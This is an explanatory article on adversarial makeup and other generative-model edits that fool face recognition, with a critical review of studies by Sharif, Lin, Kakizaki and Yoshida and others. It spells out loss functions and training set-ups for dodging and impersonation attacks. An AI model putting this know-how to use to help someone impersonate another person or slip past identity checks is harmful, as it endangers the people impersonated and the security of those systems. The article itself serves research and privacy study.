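# Adversarial Makeup: Using CycleGAN and Other Generative Models to Mislead Face Recognition

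## How face recognition decides and what an attack changes

Adversarial makeup is designed to make face-recognition software misidentify the wearer while people still recognise them. Researchers have created it with several kinds of generative model (neural networks that produce images), including CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style into another, here from bare faces to made-up ones. The makeup can be edited into a photograph or applied to a person's skin.

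Someone could wear adversarial makeup to get past a watchlist camera or unlock another person's phone. People could also add it to their holiday photographs so that a company collecting faces from the internet cannot link the pictures to a name. The computation is much the same in both cases, and it starts from how a recognition system turns a picture into a decision.

### From camera image to match

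A recogniser is a neural network that turns a face image into an identity label or, more often today, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the face. A deployed system processes the camera picture before the recogniser receives it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software detects the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks fall on a standard template, and crops the result, typically to 112 by 112 pixels. These steps are called the front end. They change the makeup along with the face, so an attack must still work after them.

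The crop then goes through the network. In the set-up of *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition benchmark, the output is an embedding of 512 numbers. To compare two faces, the system takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a 512-dimensional space. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

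Training makes the angle informative about identity. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) explains one method, which uses three photographs at a time: an anchor, a second picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else. The training penalises the network unless the anchor is closer to the second picture than to the stranger's by a fixed margin. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes a different family, the margin-based softmax losses, as a dominant approach. These train the network to sort faces into identities, with the sorting objective modified to push the identities further apart. Both methods should give photographs of one person similar directions despite changes in light, pose and expression.

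A face recognition system treats two images as the same person when their similarity is above a threshold. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a camera surveillance system, sets this threshold at 0.35. A system may compare a face with a single image, such as a traveller's passport photo, or search a list of enrolled people and report the best match above the threshold.

No threshold avoids every error. In *UFPR-PEs*, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs separate almost perfectly for sharp frontal faces but overlap heavily for profiles, covered faces and low-resolution images. The false-accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that a system wrongly accepts as matches at a given threshold. Researchers commonly aim for 1%, though some published thresholds miss that target. Lowering the rate also makes the system reject more correct matches. In *Accessorize to a Crime*,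 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tuned a recogniser of 143 people that outputs a probability for each identity. At a threshold of 0.90, it accepted 92.01% of correct identifications and 0.4% of false ones. Reducing false acceptances to zero lowered correct acceptances to 41.42%, which they judged unusable.

### Dodging and impersonation

As an invented example, suppose a system has a threshold of 0.40 and a woman called Ana scores 0.65 at the camera against her enrolled photograph, so the system recognises her. In a dodging attack, computed makeup stops her from matching her own photograph by lowering that score to 0.35. In an impersonation attack, the makeup is computed to make her match someone else. Ana normally scores 0.10 against a photograph of Bea, a stranger, but makeup computed with Bea's picture as the goal raises that score to 0.45, and the system identifies Ana as Bea.

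Dodging should be easier than impersonation, as Sharif and colleagues point out, because any wrong answer will do. But a successful impersonation does not guarantee a dodge. Suppose that in Bea's makeup Ana still scores 0.50 against her own photograph. A gate that compares her only with Bea's passport lets her through, while a search over a list containing both women reports Ana. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite experiments by Zhou and colleagues that found this gap on recognisers the attacker could not inspect. The gap matters for privacy because a person who wants to stay unidentified needs the dodge, yet much of the literature on protecting photographs reports impersonation in its main results tables.

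Changing the threshold also has opposite effects on the two goals. Lowering it to 0.30 makes Ana's dodge at 0.35 fail but makes it easier for her to impersonate Bea. An attack success rate, the share of altered images that achieve the attack's goal, therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

The attacker's knowledge of the recogniser matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recogniser's architecture and parameters and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to them. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the attacker then usually computes the change on a surrogate model, a recogniser they can inspect, and relies on transfer, meaning that the change also works on a recogniser that was not used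 to compute it.

An attack made for one network might not transfer to another, because the two networks' embeddings use unrelated coordinates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that comparing one network's embeddings directly with another's does no better than chance at telling whether two faces match, with a mean score of about 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Fitting a simple linear map from one space to the other raised the mean score to between 0.955 and 0.987 on three datasets. Separately trained networks therefore seem to arrange faces in much the same pattern. This makes transfer plausible, but the experiment used ordinary photographs, and an attack may exploit quirks that two networks do not share.

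### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that such inputs can be found systematically, with changes too small for a person to see. Sharif and colleagues give the formulation. For an image *x* and a target identity *t*, the attacker looks for the change *r* that minimises

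|*f*(*x* + *r*) − *h*ₜ| + κ|*r*|

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Here *f*(*x* + *r*) is the list of probabilities that the recogniser outputs, and *h*ₜ is the list the attacker would like to get, with 1 for the target and 0 for everybody else. The first term shrinks as the recogniser moves toward the wrong answer, the second shrinks as the change gets smaller, and κ sets the exchange rate between them.

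The attacker uses gradient descent, the method used to train networks, but keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the image a little at a time. If the recogniser outputs embeddings, dodging means lowering the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered face and the person's own photograph, while impersonation means raising the similarity between those of the altered face and the target's photograph.

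Many papers replace the second term with a hard limit on how far any pixel value may move, such as 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Such faint noise may work because each artificial neuron adds up many inputs, so tiny changes that push the same way can add up to a large change in its output. The attack's success depends heavily on the limit. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed a standard noise attack on some recognisers and tested it on others, resizing the whole photograph to fit the network. Dodging succeeded for 3.2% of images at a limit of 8 steps and for 96.3% at 32.

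Makeup works under a different constraint. Red lipstick changes the pixels of the mouth by far more than 16 steps, and nobody thinks it strange. Researchers call such changes unrestricted because their size has no cap. The result only has to look like something a person might ordinarily wear, so the aim is to be inconspicuous (visible but not suspicious) rather than imperceptible. This aim is harder to define mathematically, because pixel differences are easy to measure but there is no formula for "ordinary-looking".

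### Why the change has to stay on the face

A person who edits a photograph before posting it can alter any pixel, including the wall behind them. A person walking past a camera cannot. As Wang and colleagues note, an attacker in the physical world controls their own face and not the background, so the attack must be face-constrained. The survey expresses this with a mask *M*, a map that is 1 where the attacker may change the picture and 0 elsewhere:

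*x*ₐ = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *p*

The altered image *x*ₐ matches the original *x* outside the mask and the computed pattern *p* inside it. For makeup, the mask might cover the eyelids, the lips or all of the skin.

Faint noise would fail on a real face even without the background problem. When Sharif and colleagues let the attack change any pixel of the face in a digital image, it succeeded every time, with a mean change of 1.7 per pixel. But they found that printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the change itself.

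They put the attack on eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. The program drew the frames onto photographs of the wearer and adjusted the frames' colours by gradient descent. It used several photographs at once so that one pattern would work despite small changes in pose and expression. Two penalties discouraged abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

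Three of the paper's authors wore the printed frames in front of two recognisers that they could inspect fully. Five of the six dodging attempts succeeded in at least 97% of images. In the sixth, the normal frames failed in every image, but a larger pair covering 10% of the picture succeeded in 80%. Four impersonation attempts worked in at least 87% of images and two in about 16%. Those two dropped to zero when the recogniser's confidence also had to pass its threshold. The sessions took place at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows. The results show that a worn object can carry the attack, but with only three wearers they are weak evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

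### Generative adversarial networks

The frames still looked odd, and their designers had no equation for "looks like real glasses". A generative adversarial network, or GAN, needs no such equation because it learns from examples. Its generator network *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. Its discriminator network *D* receives both real and generated images, and outputs a number that should be near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts *D* to increase log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), summed over real images *x* and random inputs *z*, which trains *D* to tell real images from generated ones. The next step adjusts *G* to decrease log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), which trains *G* to produce images that *D* scores as real. If training goes well, the generated images come to resemble the real ones.

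Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a GAN on pictures of real eyeglass designs and added a third network, the recogniser under attack, whose parameters stayed fixed. The generator received two signals in a ratio of one to three, one from the discriminator for realism and one for misleading the recogniser. Later work on adversarial makeup used the same basic arrangement, with a face in place of the glasses.

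Three people wearing the new eyeglass frames moved their heads in front of four recognisers. They avoided being identified in an average of 97% of video frames, against 67% with the 2016 method. They successfully impersonated their target in an average of 68%, against 31%. The 68% overstates how well impersonation works, because the team replaced targets that proved too hard with others picked at random, and one wearer needed four tries.

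The study also tested whether capping pixel changes helps to hide an attack. With a tight cap on the colours of the frames, digital dodging succeeded in only 37 to 85% of attempts, depending on the recogniser, and impersonation in at most 13%. A looser cap restored most of the attack's success, but the patterns looked unnatural. When 301 people sorted designs into real and computer-made, they marked 30% of these patterns as real, compared with 49% of the GAN's digital designs and 61% of real ones. Participants saw flat pictures of the patterns rather than glasses being worn, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute numbers. The results suggest that when an attack must fit into a small visible area, training a generator to make realistic designs works better than capping pixel changes.

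Digital dodging patterns computed on VGG recognisers also worked on their OpenFace counterparts in 63% and 88% of attempts, while patterns computed on the OpenFace recognisers worked on the VGG ones in 10% and 12%. A reported transfer rate can therefore depend heavily on which recogniser served as the surrogate.

### What ordinary makeup already does

Guetta and colleagues point out that a practical weakness of glasses is that checkpoint staff often ask people to take them off. Makeup stays on, and it disturbs recognition even when it is applied without the help of an algorithm. The size of that effect is the baseline for every later claim.

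Antitza Dantcheva, Cunjian Chen and Arun Ross made the first systematic study of makeup's effect on face recognition in 2012, using two collections of photographs that West Virginia University's *Makeup Dataset* page describes in their published form. YMU (YouTube Makeup) has 151 women from makeup tutorials, usually with two pictures before makeup and two after. VMU (Virtual Makeup) has 51 women whose photographs the researchers altered with software to add lipstick, eye makeup or a full makeover. The three researchers summarise their tests of four recognition algorithms on 99 of the YMU women in *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013). Errors rose substantially when only one picture in a pair had makeup, compared with pairs in which both or neither did. Eye makeup had the strongest effect.

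Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch (2019), in *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition*, report the equal error rate for one of the four algorithms, which is the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. On YMU it was 3.78% without makeup and 15.89% with it. On the three kinds of digital makeup in VMU it was between 2.90% and 5.44%. Some of the increase on YMU may have other causes, since pose and expression vary and a few women changed their hair drastically between pictures. Rathgeb and colleagues also cite an experiment in which makeup improved identification when both pictures showed a similar style, perhaps because it brought out distinctive features. The SPIE article cites a finding that light makeup makes a face slightly easier for humans to recognise and heavy makeup makes it harder.

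The 2012 algorithms relied on texture measurements that engineers designed by hand. Rathgeb and colleagues expected deep networks, which learn from very large and varied collections, to cope better with makeup, and called for benchmarks to check. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *FM2u-Net*, later tested four deep recognisers on three makeup datasets and found that they were still much less accurate than on ordinary photographs. They attributed the drop especially to heavy makeup on the eyes and mouth. People can also use makeup to impersonate someone without a generative model. Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues (2017), in *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup*, studied makeup that people had applied by hand to resemble somebody else.

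Guetta and colleagues provide the most useful baseline for computed makeup because they filmed real people in a corridor and used ArcFace, a modern deep recogniser. Among video frames in which it detected a face, their system identified the 20 participants in only 47.57% when they wore no makeup and 33.73% when they wore random natural-looking makeup. Ordinary makeup therefore removed nearly a third of the identifications, so the effect of computed makeup should be measured as the further drop below 33.73%.

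## Training CycleGAN to apply makeup that misleads a recogniser

The random makeup in the corridor test lowered recognition by accident. Lowering it deliberately requires a generator that can put believable makeup on a given face and a way to control which makeup it applies. CycleGAN was already available as the generator. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) demonstrated it on horses and zebras, summer and winter landscapes, and photographs and Monet paintings.

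### Learning from photographs that do not match

Photographs of the same person with and without makeup, in the same pose and light, hardly exist, because people move while makeup is being applied. A network that applies makeup can therefore rarely be trained by comparing its output, pixel by pixel, with a photograph of the real result. Chang, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *PairedCycleGAN*, collected frames from YouTube makeup tutorials, using the first quarter of each video for bare faces and the last quarter for finished makeup. These frames did not line up as pairs either, so they treated them as two separate sets, with 1,148 bare faces and 1,044 made-up ones.

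Other collections have the same form. *FFHQ-Makeup* (2025) describes one with 2,719 made-up and 1,115 bare faces, and another with 302 and 333. According to *MagicMakeup* (2026), real pairs showing the same person in a similar pose are still rare, and the available images are often only 256 by 256 pixels. Several recent projects, including *FFHQ-Makeup*, therefore create synthetic pairs. *MagicMakeup* argues that many synthetic pairs cover a narrow range of styles and preserve identity poorly, so a network trained on them learns something different from real makeup.

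Unpaired training needs only a set *X* of bare faces and a set *Y* of made-up faces, which may show different people in different poses. The network learns what distinguishes one set from the other. CycleGAN is also fairly well suited to makeup. Zhu and colleagues found that it often succeeded at changing colours and textures but mostly failed at changing shapes. When trained to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the picture. Makeup doesn't change the shape of the face, but Chang and colleagues point out that it does more than recolour, since eyeliner and lashes add edges and lipstick changes how shiny the lips are.

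*Anchoring on Reality* (2026) explains that methods trained without pairs have no correct answer to compare the output with, so they often struggle to place makeup precisely or to reproduce fine details such as glitter. Chang and colleagues note that a plain CycleGAN receives only a face, so it can learn only a "general make-you-look-good makeup" and cannot copy a chosen style. They gave their generator a second photograph to copy the makeup from, a task known as makeup transfer. This limit matters less to an attacker than to someone who wants a particular lipstick, because the attacker can use any style that passes for makeup and misleads the recogniser.

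### Two generators, two discriminators and three losses

CycleGAN trains four networks together. The generator *G* adds makeup to a bare face, and a second generator, *F*, removes makeup. The discriminator *D*_Y tries to tell real faces with makeup from the output of *G*, while the discriminator *D*_X does the same for real bare faces and the output of *F*.

Each training step starts with a bare face *x* and an unrelated face *y* with makeup. *G* adds makeup to *x*, and *F* removes it from *y*. *F* then removes the makeup that *G* added, and *G* puts makeup back on the face that *F* cleaned. The training algorithm computes its losses, the numbers it is designed to reduce, from these images.

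The GAN loss measures whether the output looks like a member of the right set. It is the same as in an ordinary GAN, except that *G* starts from a face instead of random numbers:

L_GAN(*G*, *D*_Y) = E_y[log *D*_Y(*y*)] + E_x[log(1 − *D*_Y(*G*(*x*)))]

Here E means the average over the images in a set. *F* and *D*_X have a matching loss. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable. Their discriminators classify overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels rather than the whole image. On a face that fills a 256-pixel image, one patch covers roughly an eye and the skin around it. Such a discriminator should be better at detecting odd skin texture than mismatched eyes.

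The GAN loss alone leaves *G* far too much freedom, because it asks only that the outputs, taken together, resemble made-up faces. *G* could respond to a photograph of Ana with a convincing picture of some other woman in makeup. It could even produce the same woman for every input, a failure known as mode collapse. The cycle loss is meant to prevent this:

L_cyc(*G*, *F*) = E_x[‖*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*‖₁] + E_y[‖*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*‖₁]

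Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. If *G* gave everybody the same face, *F* could not recover Ana's face from it, and the first half of this loss would be large. *G* therefore has to keep enough of Ana's face in its output for *F* to restore it.

Zhu and colleagues removed the losses one at a time to test how much each contributes. They used street scenes with known correct answers and had the network translate photographs into maps that label each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. The full method labelled 58% of pixels correctly, and its average accuracy per category was 22%. Without the cycle loss, the figures fell to 53% and 11%, and the network drew the same map for every photograph. With the cycle loss alone, only 10% of pixels were correct. When the network translated maps into photographs, however, checking only one of the two cycles worked slightly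 better than checking both. A network trained on real pairs labelled 85% of pixels correctly, which suggests how much accuracy can be lost by training without them. Because these results come from street scenes, they support the design in general but are only weak evidence of how well it paints faces.

Even the cycle loss does not guarantee that *G* preserves Ana's identity. It requires only that *F* can undo whatever *G* does. If *G* turned each bare face into a picture of a different person wearing makeup, in a fixed way that *F* could reverse, the cycle loss would be zero. Zhu and colleagues saw milder versions of this problem. Their network sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and it often turned Monet's daytime scenes into sunset photographs, since neither loss penalised the change in light.

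They dealt with the changed colours by adding an identity loss:

L_id(*G*, *F*) = E_y[‖*G*(*y*) − *y*‖₁] + E_x[‖*F*(*x*) − *x*‖₁]

Here *G* receives a face that already wears makeup, and the loss penalises any change it makes. *F* likewise has to leave bare faces alone. The name comes from mathematics, where an identity mapping returns its input unchanged. Nothing in the formula checks who the person is. (Chang and colleagues use the same name for something else, the half of the cycle loss that starts from a bare face.)

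The training objective is a weighted sum of the losses. Zhu and colleagues gave the cycle loss a weight of 10 in all their experiments. They used the identity loss, with a weight of 5, only for some tasks, such as turning paintings into photographs.

The discriminators respond to any difference between the two sets of pictures, whether or not it has to do with the intended change, and no choice of weights removes this weakness. CycleGAN failed on a photograph of a man riding a horse, for instance, because its training pictures of horses and zebras contained no riders. If the faces with makeup in a training set came from different cameras than those without, or included many more women, *G* could learn to reproduce those differences along with the makeup.

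### Putting the recogniser into the training

*Generating Adversarial Examples By Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhu, Lu and Chiang, 2019) was the first attempt to combine generated makeup with an attack. (The first author is Zheng-An Zhu, not Jun-Yan Zhu of CycleGAN.) The conference paper joined two networks, one that transferred makeup to a face and one that carried out the attack.

Two years later, Lin and colleagues (2021) built the attack into CycleGAN's training and then tried the result on a real face. They connected *G* to a recogniser with the VGG-16 architecture, an image network with 16 layers of adjustable parameters. Given a face, this recogniser computes a raw score, called a logit, for each person on a fixed list and picks the person with the highest logit. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities.

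During training, the made-up face from *G* goes to the recogniser as well as to the discriminator, and an additional loss measures how far the recogniser is from making a mistake:

L_att = max(*Z*ₜ − max_{i≠t} *Z*ᵢ, −κ)

*Z*ₜ is the logit of the person in the picture, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among everyone else. The difference between the two is positive while the recogniser identifies the person correctly. Training reduces this difference by lowering the correct person's logit, raising the highest of the others, or both. Once the difference falls below zero, the recogniser misidentifies the person.

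The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ, so once the rival leads by κ, increasing the lead doesn't reduce the loss further. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that with κ at zero, the attack can stop right at the boundary, where any slight further change may restore the correct answer. Lin and colleagues set κ to 5. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a lead of 5 makes the rival e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the true person. This lead provides room for the errors someone will make when copying the makeup by hand.

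The formula comes from a well-known family of attacks that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed for faint noise. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an iterative noise attack, gives it in the same form, alongside a second term that keeps the noise small. It adds that a higher κ often produces attacks that transfer better to other models but need larger changes to the image. In the makeup version, CycleGAN's losses replace the term that limits the noise. They don't limit how much a pixel can change, as long as the picture looks like a face wearing makeup and *F* can recover the original from it.

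This is a dodging attack, since the formula rewards any wrong answer. It still tends to settle on one person because only the highest logit among the wrong candidates enters the calculation. Once Bea has the highest, each training step tends to raise her logit further.

### Blurring the makeup

A generator that can set every pixel may mislead the recogniser with details that no one could paint on a face. Lin and colleagues discouraged this with a Gaussian blur, which they meant to imitate imprecise application. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, giving the nearest pixels the most weight. In their survey, Wang and colleagues say that the blur softens the edges of the makeup so that the colours blend into the skin.

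Blurring should help because it weakens thin lines far more than broad patches. With a standard deviation of two pixels, a value chosen here only for illustration, a line one pixel wide keeps about 20% of its contrast, while the centre of a patch 20 pixels wide keeps practically all of it. An attack that relies on thin lines would therefore lose most of its effect, but broad areas of colour, which are also the easiest to copy with a brush, would still reach the recogniser.

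### How the losses pull against each other

The complete objective for the generators is

L = L_GAN + 100 · L_cyc + 50 · L_id + L_att

where L_GAN now covers both directions. The cycle and identity weights are ten times those of the original CycleGAN, in the same ratio of two to one. Their size matters because the attack and the cycle loss want different things, a conflict that *Protecting Facial Privacy*, a later paper on makeup transfer, set out to resolve.

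Suppose the recogniser can identify three people, Ana, Bea and Carla, and that further training could move *G* towards light or heavy makeup. All the numbers in this table are invented. The cycle and identity losses are average differences per pixel.

| | Light makeup | Heavy makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for Ana, Bea, Carla | 9.0, 6.5, 4.0 | 3.0, 9.5, 5.0 |
| Ana's logit minus the best rival's | 2.5 | −6.5 |
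| Attack loss with κ = 5 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| GAN loss | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cycle loss × 100 | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.08 × 100 = 8.0 |
| Identity loss × 50 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.7 |

With the light makeup, the recogniser still identifies Ana. With the heavy makeup, it misidentifies her as Bea by a wide margin, but the total loss is slightly higher, so training would favour the light makeup, which fails as an attack. The loss is higher because the heavy makeup makes it harder for *F* to restore Ana's bare face, and at a weight of 100, an extra error of 0.01 per pixel raises the loss as much as a gain of one logit lowers it. With the original CycleGAN weights of 10 and 5, the totals would be 3.25 for the light makeup and −3.3 for the heavy one, so training would clearly favour the heavy makeup.

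Training can also produce makeup between the light and heavy versions. The heavy makeup gives Bea a lead of 6.5, but only the first 5 count, so *G* can tone the makeup down until the lead shrinks to 5 without raising the attack loss. If doing so reduced the cycle loss from 0.08 to 0.07, the total would fall to 4.7, which beats the light makeup. The objective thus roughly favours makeup that misleads the recogniser by the required margin while changing the face as little as possible. No term directly measures whether people would still recognise Ana or find her makeup odd. The losses only approximate this by rewarding faces that resemble the training pictures and that *F* can turn back into the originals.

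### The test on eight colleagues

Lin and colleagues recruited eight members of their laboratory for the recogniser to tell apart. They used 2,286 training images and 361 images of faces wearing makeup. The attack was white-box. Someone copied the computed makeup onto the attacker's face by hand. Wang and colleagues write that makeup artists did this, but Lin and colleagues do not say who did.

The recogniser misidentified the made-up attacker in every video frame. In 34% of the frames it labelled him as one colleague. An even spread of errors across the seven other people would have given each about 14%, so the errors were clustered, as one would expect from a loss that favours the highest-scoring wrong identity. The attack did not aim to impersonate anyone, and 34% would be a low success rate for one that did.

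The 0% and 34% figures are safer to quote than the paper's 84% and 96%, which have two conflicting descriptions. The text presents 84% and 96% as the accuracy of the attack, but a figure caption presents them as the rates at which the recogniser classified the attacker as himself. These descriptions are nearly opposite, since an attack has mostly failed if the recogniser still identifies the attacker in 84% of cases. The caption would make sense if the numbers were a baseline measured without the adversarial makeup, but then they could not also be success rates.

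Even the 0% is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because the recogniser performs closed-set classification. It has to choose one of eight names for every face, even a stranger's, with no threshold and no "unknown" answer. To dodge it, the attacker's logit only has to fall below one colleague's. A system that compares a face with one enrolled photograph is harder to dodge in this respect, because looking slightly more like somebody else does not help unless the similarity to that photograph also falls below the threshold. An attacker whom a closed-set classifier mistakes for a colleague might still fail to pass as that colleague where a threshold applies, as two of the impersonations with printed glasses showed.

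The number of frames can also be misleading. A hundred frames of one made-up face all show the same application of makeup under much the same conditions, so they don't amount to a hundred separate trials. If the makeup happened to turn out well that day, the results would be better in all of them. To learn how often the method works, the team would have needed many people, each made up several times from scratch.

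The recogniser Lin and colleagues used is another reason to doubt that their result would carry over to other recognisers, let alone to ones the attacker cannot inspect. It was built on the VGG-16 architecture. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested a face matcher with the same architecture, and at a false-accept rate of 0.1% it accepted 56.6% of the pairs that showed the same person, while a commercial product accepted 81.0%. Lin's version was trained to recognise only eight people, from an average of fewer than 300 images each. It may have relied on features that makeup easily disturbs, such as skin tone, which a recogniser trained on millions of faces would have learned to discount. Lin and colleagues also found that the way a recogniser had been trained affected the physical attack, and that makeup computed on a pretrained network reflected that network's training data.

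The makeup pictures raise a different problem. For these, Lin and colleagues cite the collection that Chen and colleagues assembled from 107 transformations in YouTube tutorials. The women in those videos were trying to look like celebrities and used far more makeup than people ordinarily wear. They painted shadows to reshape their cheeks, redrew the outlines of their eyes and mouths, and sometimes added a beard. A generator trained on such pictures learns to apply theatrical makeup. Since the attacker was a man and the people in the makeup pictures were women, it may also have learned differences between the sexes that have nothing to do with makeup.

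Makeup of this kind shifts recognition scores even when no computation went into designing it. Chen and colleagues compared the women, before and after makeup, with the celebrities they were imitating. The commercial product's similarity scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.61 before the makeup and from 0.13 to 0.77 after it. The VGG matcher's scores also rose, but by less. Some of the attacker's success could therefore come from wearing a lot of makeup, whatever its pattern. Separating the two effects would require training a second CycleGAN on the same pictures without the attack loss, painting its makeup on the same man, and counting how often the recogniser still identified him.

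Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack can overcome errors of colour and position in hand-applied makeup. The 0% result fits that conclusion, because the hand-painted copy certainly contained such errors and the recogniser still failed. It does not measure how much the blur or the 5-logit margin contributed. In a closed set of eight people, a cruder pattern might have worked just as well when applied imprecisely.

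## Translating hair colour, glasses or a whole second face

The attack loss that Lin and colleagues added to CycleGAN compares a recogniser's scores for different people. Nothing in it is specific to makeup, so it should work with any network that edits faces. Two years earlier, Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), of the Japanese company NEC, had tested a version of this idea in *Adversarial Image Translation*. They trained networks to change a person's hair colour, add heavy makeup or add glasses, and to make a recogniser mistake the result for another person they had chosen.

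### One generator steered by labels

CycleGAN translates between two sets of pictures. Translating among four sets, such as faces with black hair, blond hair, makeup and glasses, would take twelve generators, one for each direction between each pair. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) replaces them with a single generator that receives a label *c* along with the photograph *x*. The label is a list of ones and zeros that specifies which attributes the output should have. If its positions stand for blond hair, makeup and glasses, then (1, 0, 1) means blond hair and glasses without makeup. In a test on facial expressions, one StarGAN performed the same translations as a set of CycleGANs with about fourteen times as many parameters.

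This kind of training needs labelled pictures. Both teams used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs marked yes or no for 40 attributes. One attribute is "heavy makeup", so an attacker can add makeup but can't choose the style.

StarGAN's discriminator does two jobs. It estimates whether a picture is real, as in any GAN, and it also estimates which attributes the face has. It learns the second job from real photographs and their labels. Training then penalises the generator if the requested attributes don't show in its output:

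L_cls = E[−log *D*_cls(*c* | *G*(*x*, *c*))]

Here *D*_cls(*c* | *G*(*x*, *c*)) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the requested label. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the generator's loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

A reconstruction loss plays the part of CycleGAN's cycle loss, except that the same generator runs twice:

L_rec = E[‖*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *c*′)‖₁]

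The label *c*′ describes the original photograph. If the first pass makes Ana blond, the second has to restore her dark hair and everything else in the picture.

### Choosing whom to impersonate

To this Kakizaki and Yoshida added a target loss:

L_tar = E[max(max_{i≠t} *Z*ᵢ − *Z*ₜ, κ)]

The *Z* values are the recogniser's logits for the edited picture. The formula is similar to the one Lin and colleagues used, but here *t* stands for the person the attacker wants to impersonate, so only one wrong answer counts as success. Kakizaki and Yoshida set κ to −0.3, so training requires the target's logit to exceed the runner-up's by only 0.3, which makes the target 1.35 times as probable. Lin and colleagues required a factor of 148.

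The generator's full objective was

L = L_GAN + L_cls + 10 · L_rec + λ · L_tar

with λ at 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the experiment. Each generator learned to impersonate one target, so a new target meant training again. *DiffAttack* (2026) describes this as a typical limitation of GAN-based attacks.

The recognisers were two publicly available face networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Kakizaki and Yoshida added a final layer to each and trained it to identify either 10 or 100 people from CelebA, using 20 photographs per person. They then edited photographs not used in training. The table shows the average share of edited photographs that the recogniser labelled as the target in a white-box attack.

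| Edit | VGG16, 10 people | VGG16, 100 people | ResNet50, 10 people | ResNet50, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 85% | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Makeup | 83% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Glasses | 83% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The overall average success rate is about 90%, and makeup did no better than hair colour. Some targets were much harder than others. Glasses worked in only 50% of pictures for one target, and the worst result for makeup in the groups of 10 was about 65%. Oddly, VGG16 was easier to attack with 100 possible identities than with 10, probably because the larger experiment used the higher λ and trained for longer. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of group size. The larger experiment also covers only five randomly chosen targets.

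These recognisers, like the one in Lin's laboratory, were closed-set classifiers with no threshold. Still, it is much harder to be misidentified as a specific person among 100 than as anyone else among eight.

### How much the edit does by itself

Kakizaki and Yoshida ran a control that the makeup study lacked. They trained StarGAN with λ set to zero, so that it edited faces without any attack, and measured how often the recognisers still identified the right person.

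| | VGG16, 10 people | VGG16, 100 people | ResNet50, 10 people | ResNet50, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 97% | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| Edited without the attack term | 85% | 73% | 93% | 75% |

They concluded that the recognisers are robust to simple attribute changes, which seems generous. With 100 people, VGG16's error rate rose from 5% to 27%, so somebody who only wanted to avoid being recognised would have succeeded about a quarter of the time with an ordinary edit.

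The control supports the paper's results on impersonation. If the 27% of control pictures that were misidentified were spread evenly over the 99 other names, each name would get about 0.3% of the pictures. The attack caused 96% to 98% of pictures to be identified as one chosen person, which an ordinary edit can't explain.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained StarGAN in the usual way, left it fixed and then optimised each picture separately against recognisers that compare embeddings. In one version, the optimisation could adjust only the strength of an attribute, such as how blond the hair was. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, this version impersonated the target in 0.08% to 0.31% of cases, depending on the recogniser. In the other version, the optimisation mixed the original and edited faces inside the generator, with a separate mixing weight for every position and channel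 of an internal layer. Success rose to nearly 100% at the same false-accept rate.

So blond hair alone hardly ever makes face recognition mistake one person for another. The attack seems to depend on detail that the generator adds to the image along with the hair colour. Both studies used only digital images, which preserve such detail. Someone who dyed their hair to match the image would reproduce the colour, but the attack would probably lose most of its effect.

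Makeup may remain more effective than some other edits when face recognition is stricter. When Qiu and colleagues lowered the false-accept rate to 0.01%, edits that changed colour or the whole face, such as pale skin, kept more of their effect than local changes of shape. At that rate, a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows worked in fewer than half of cases.

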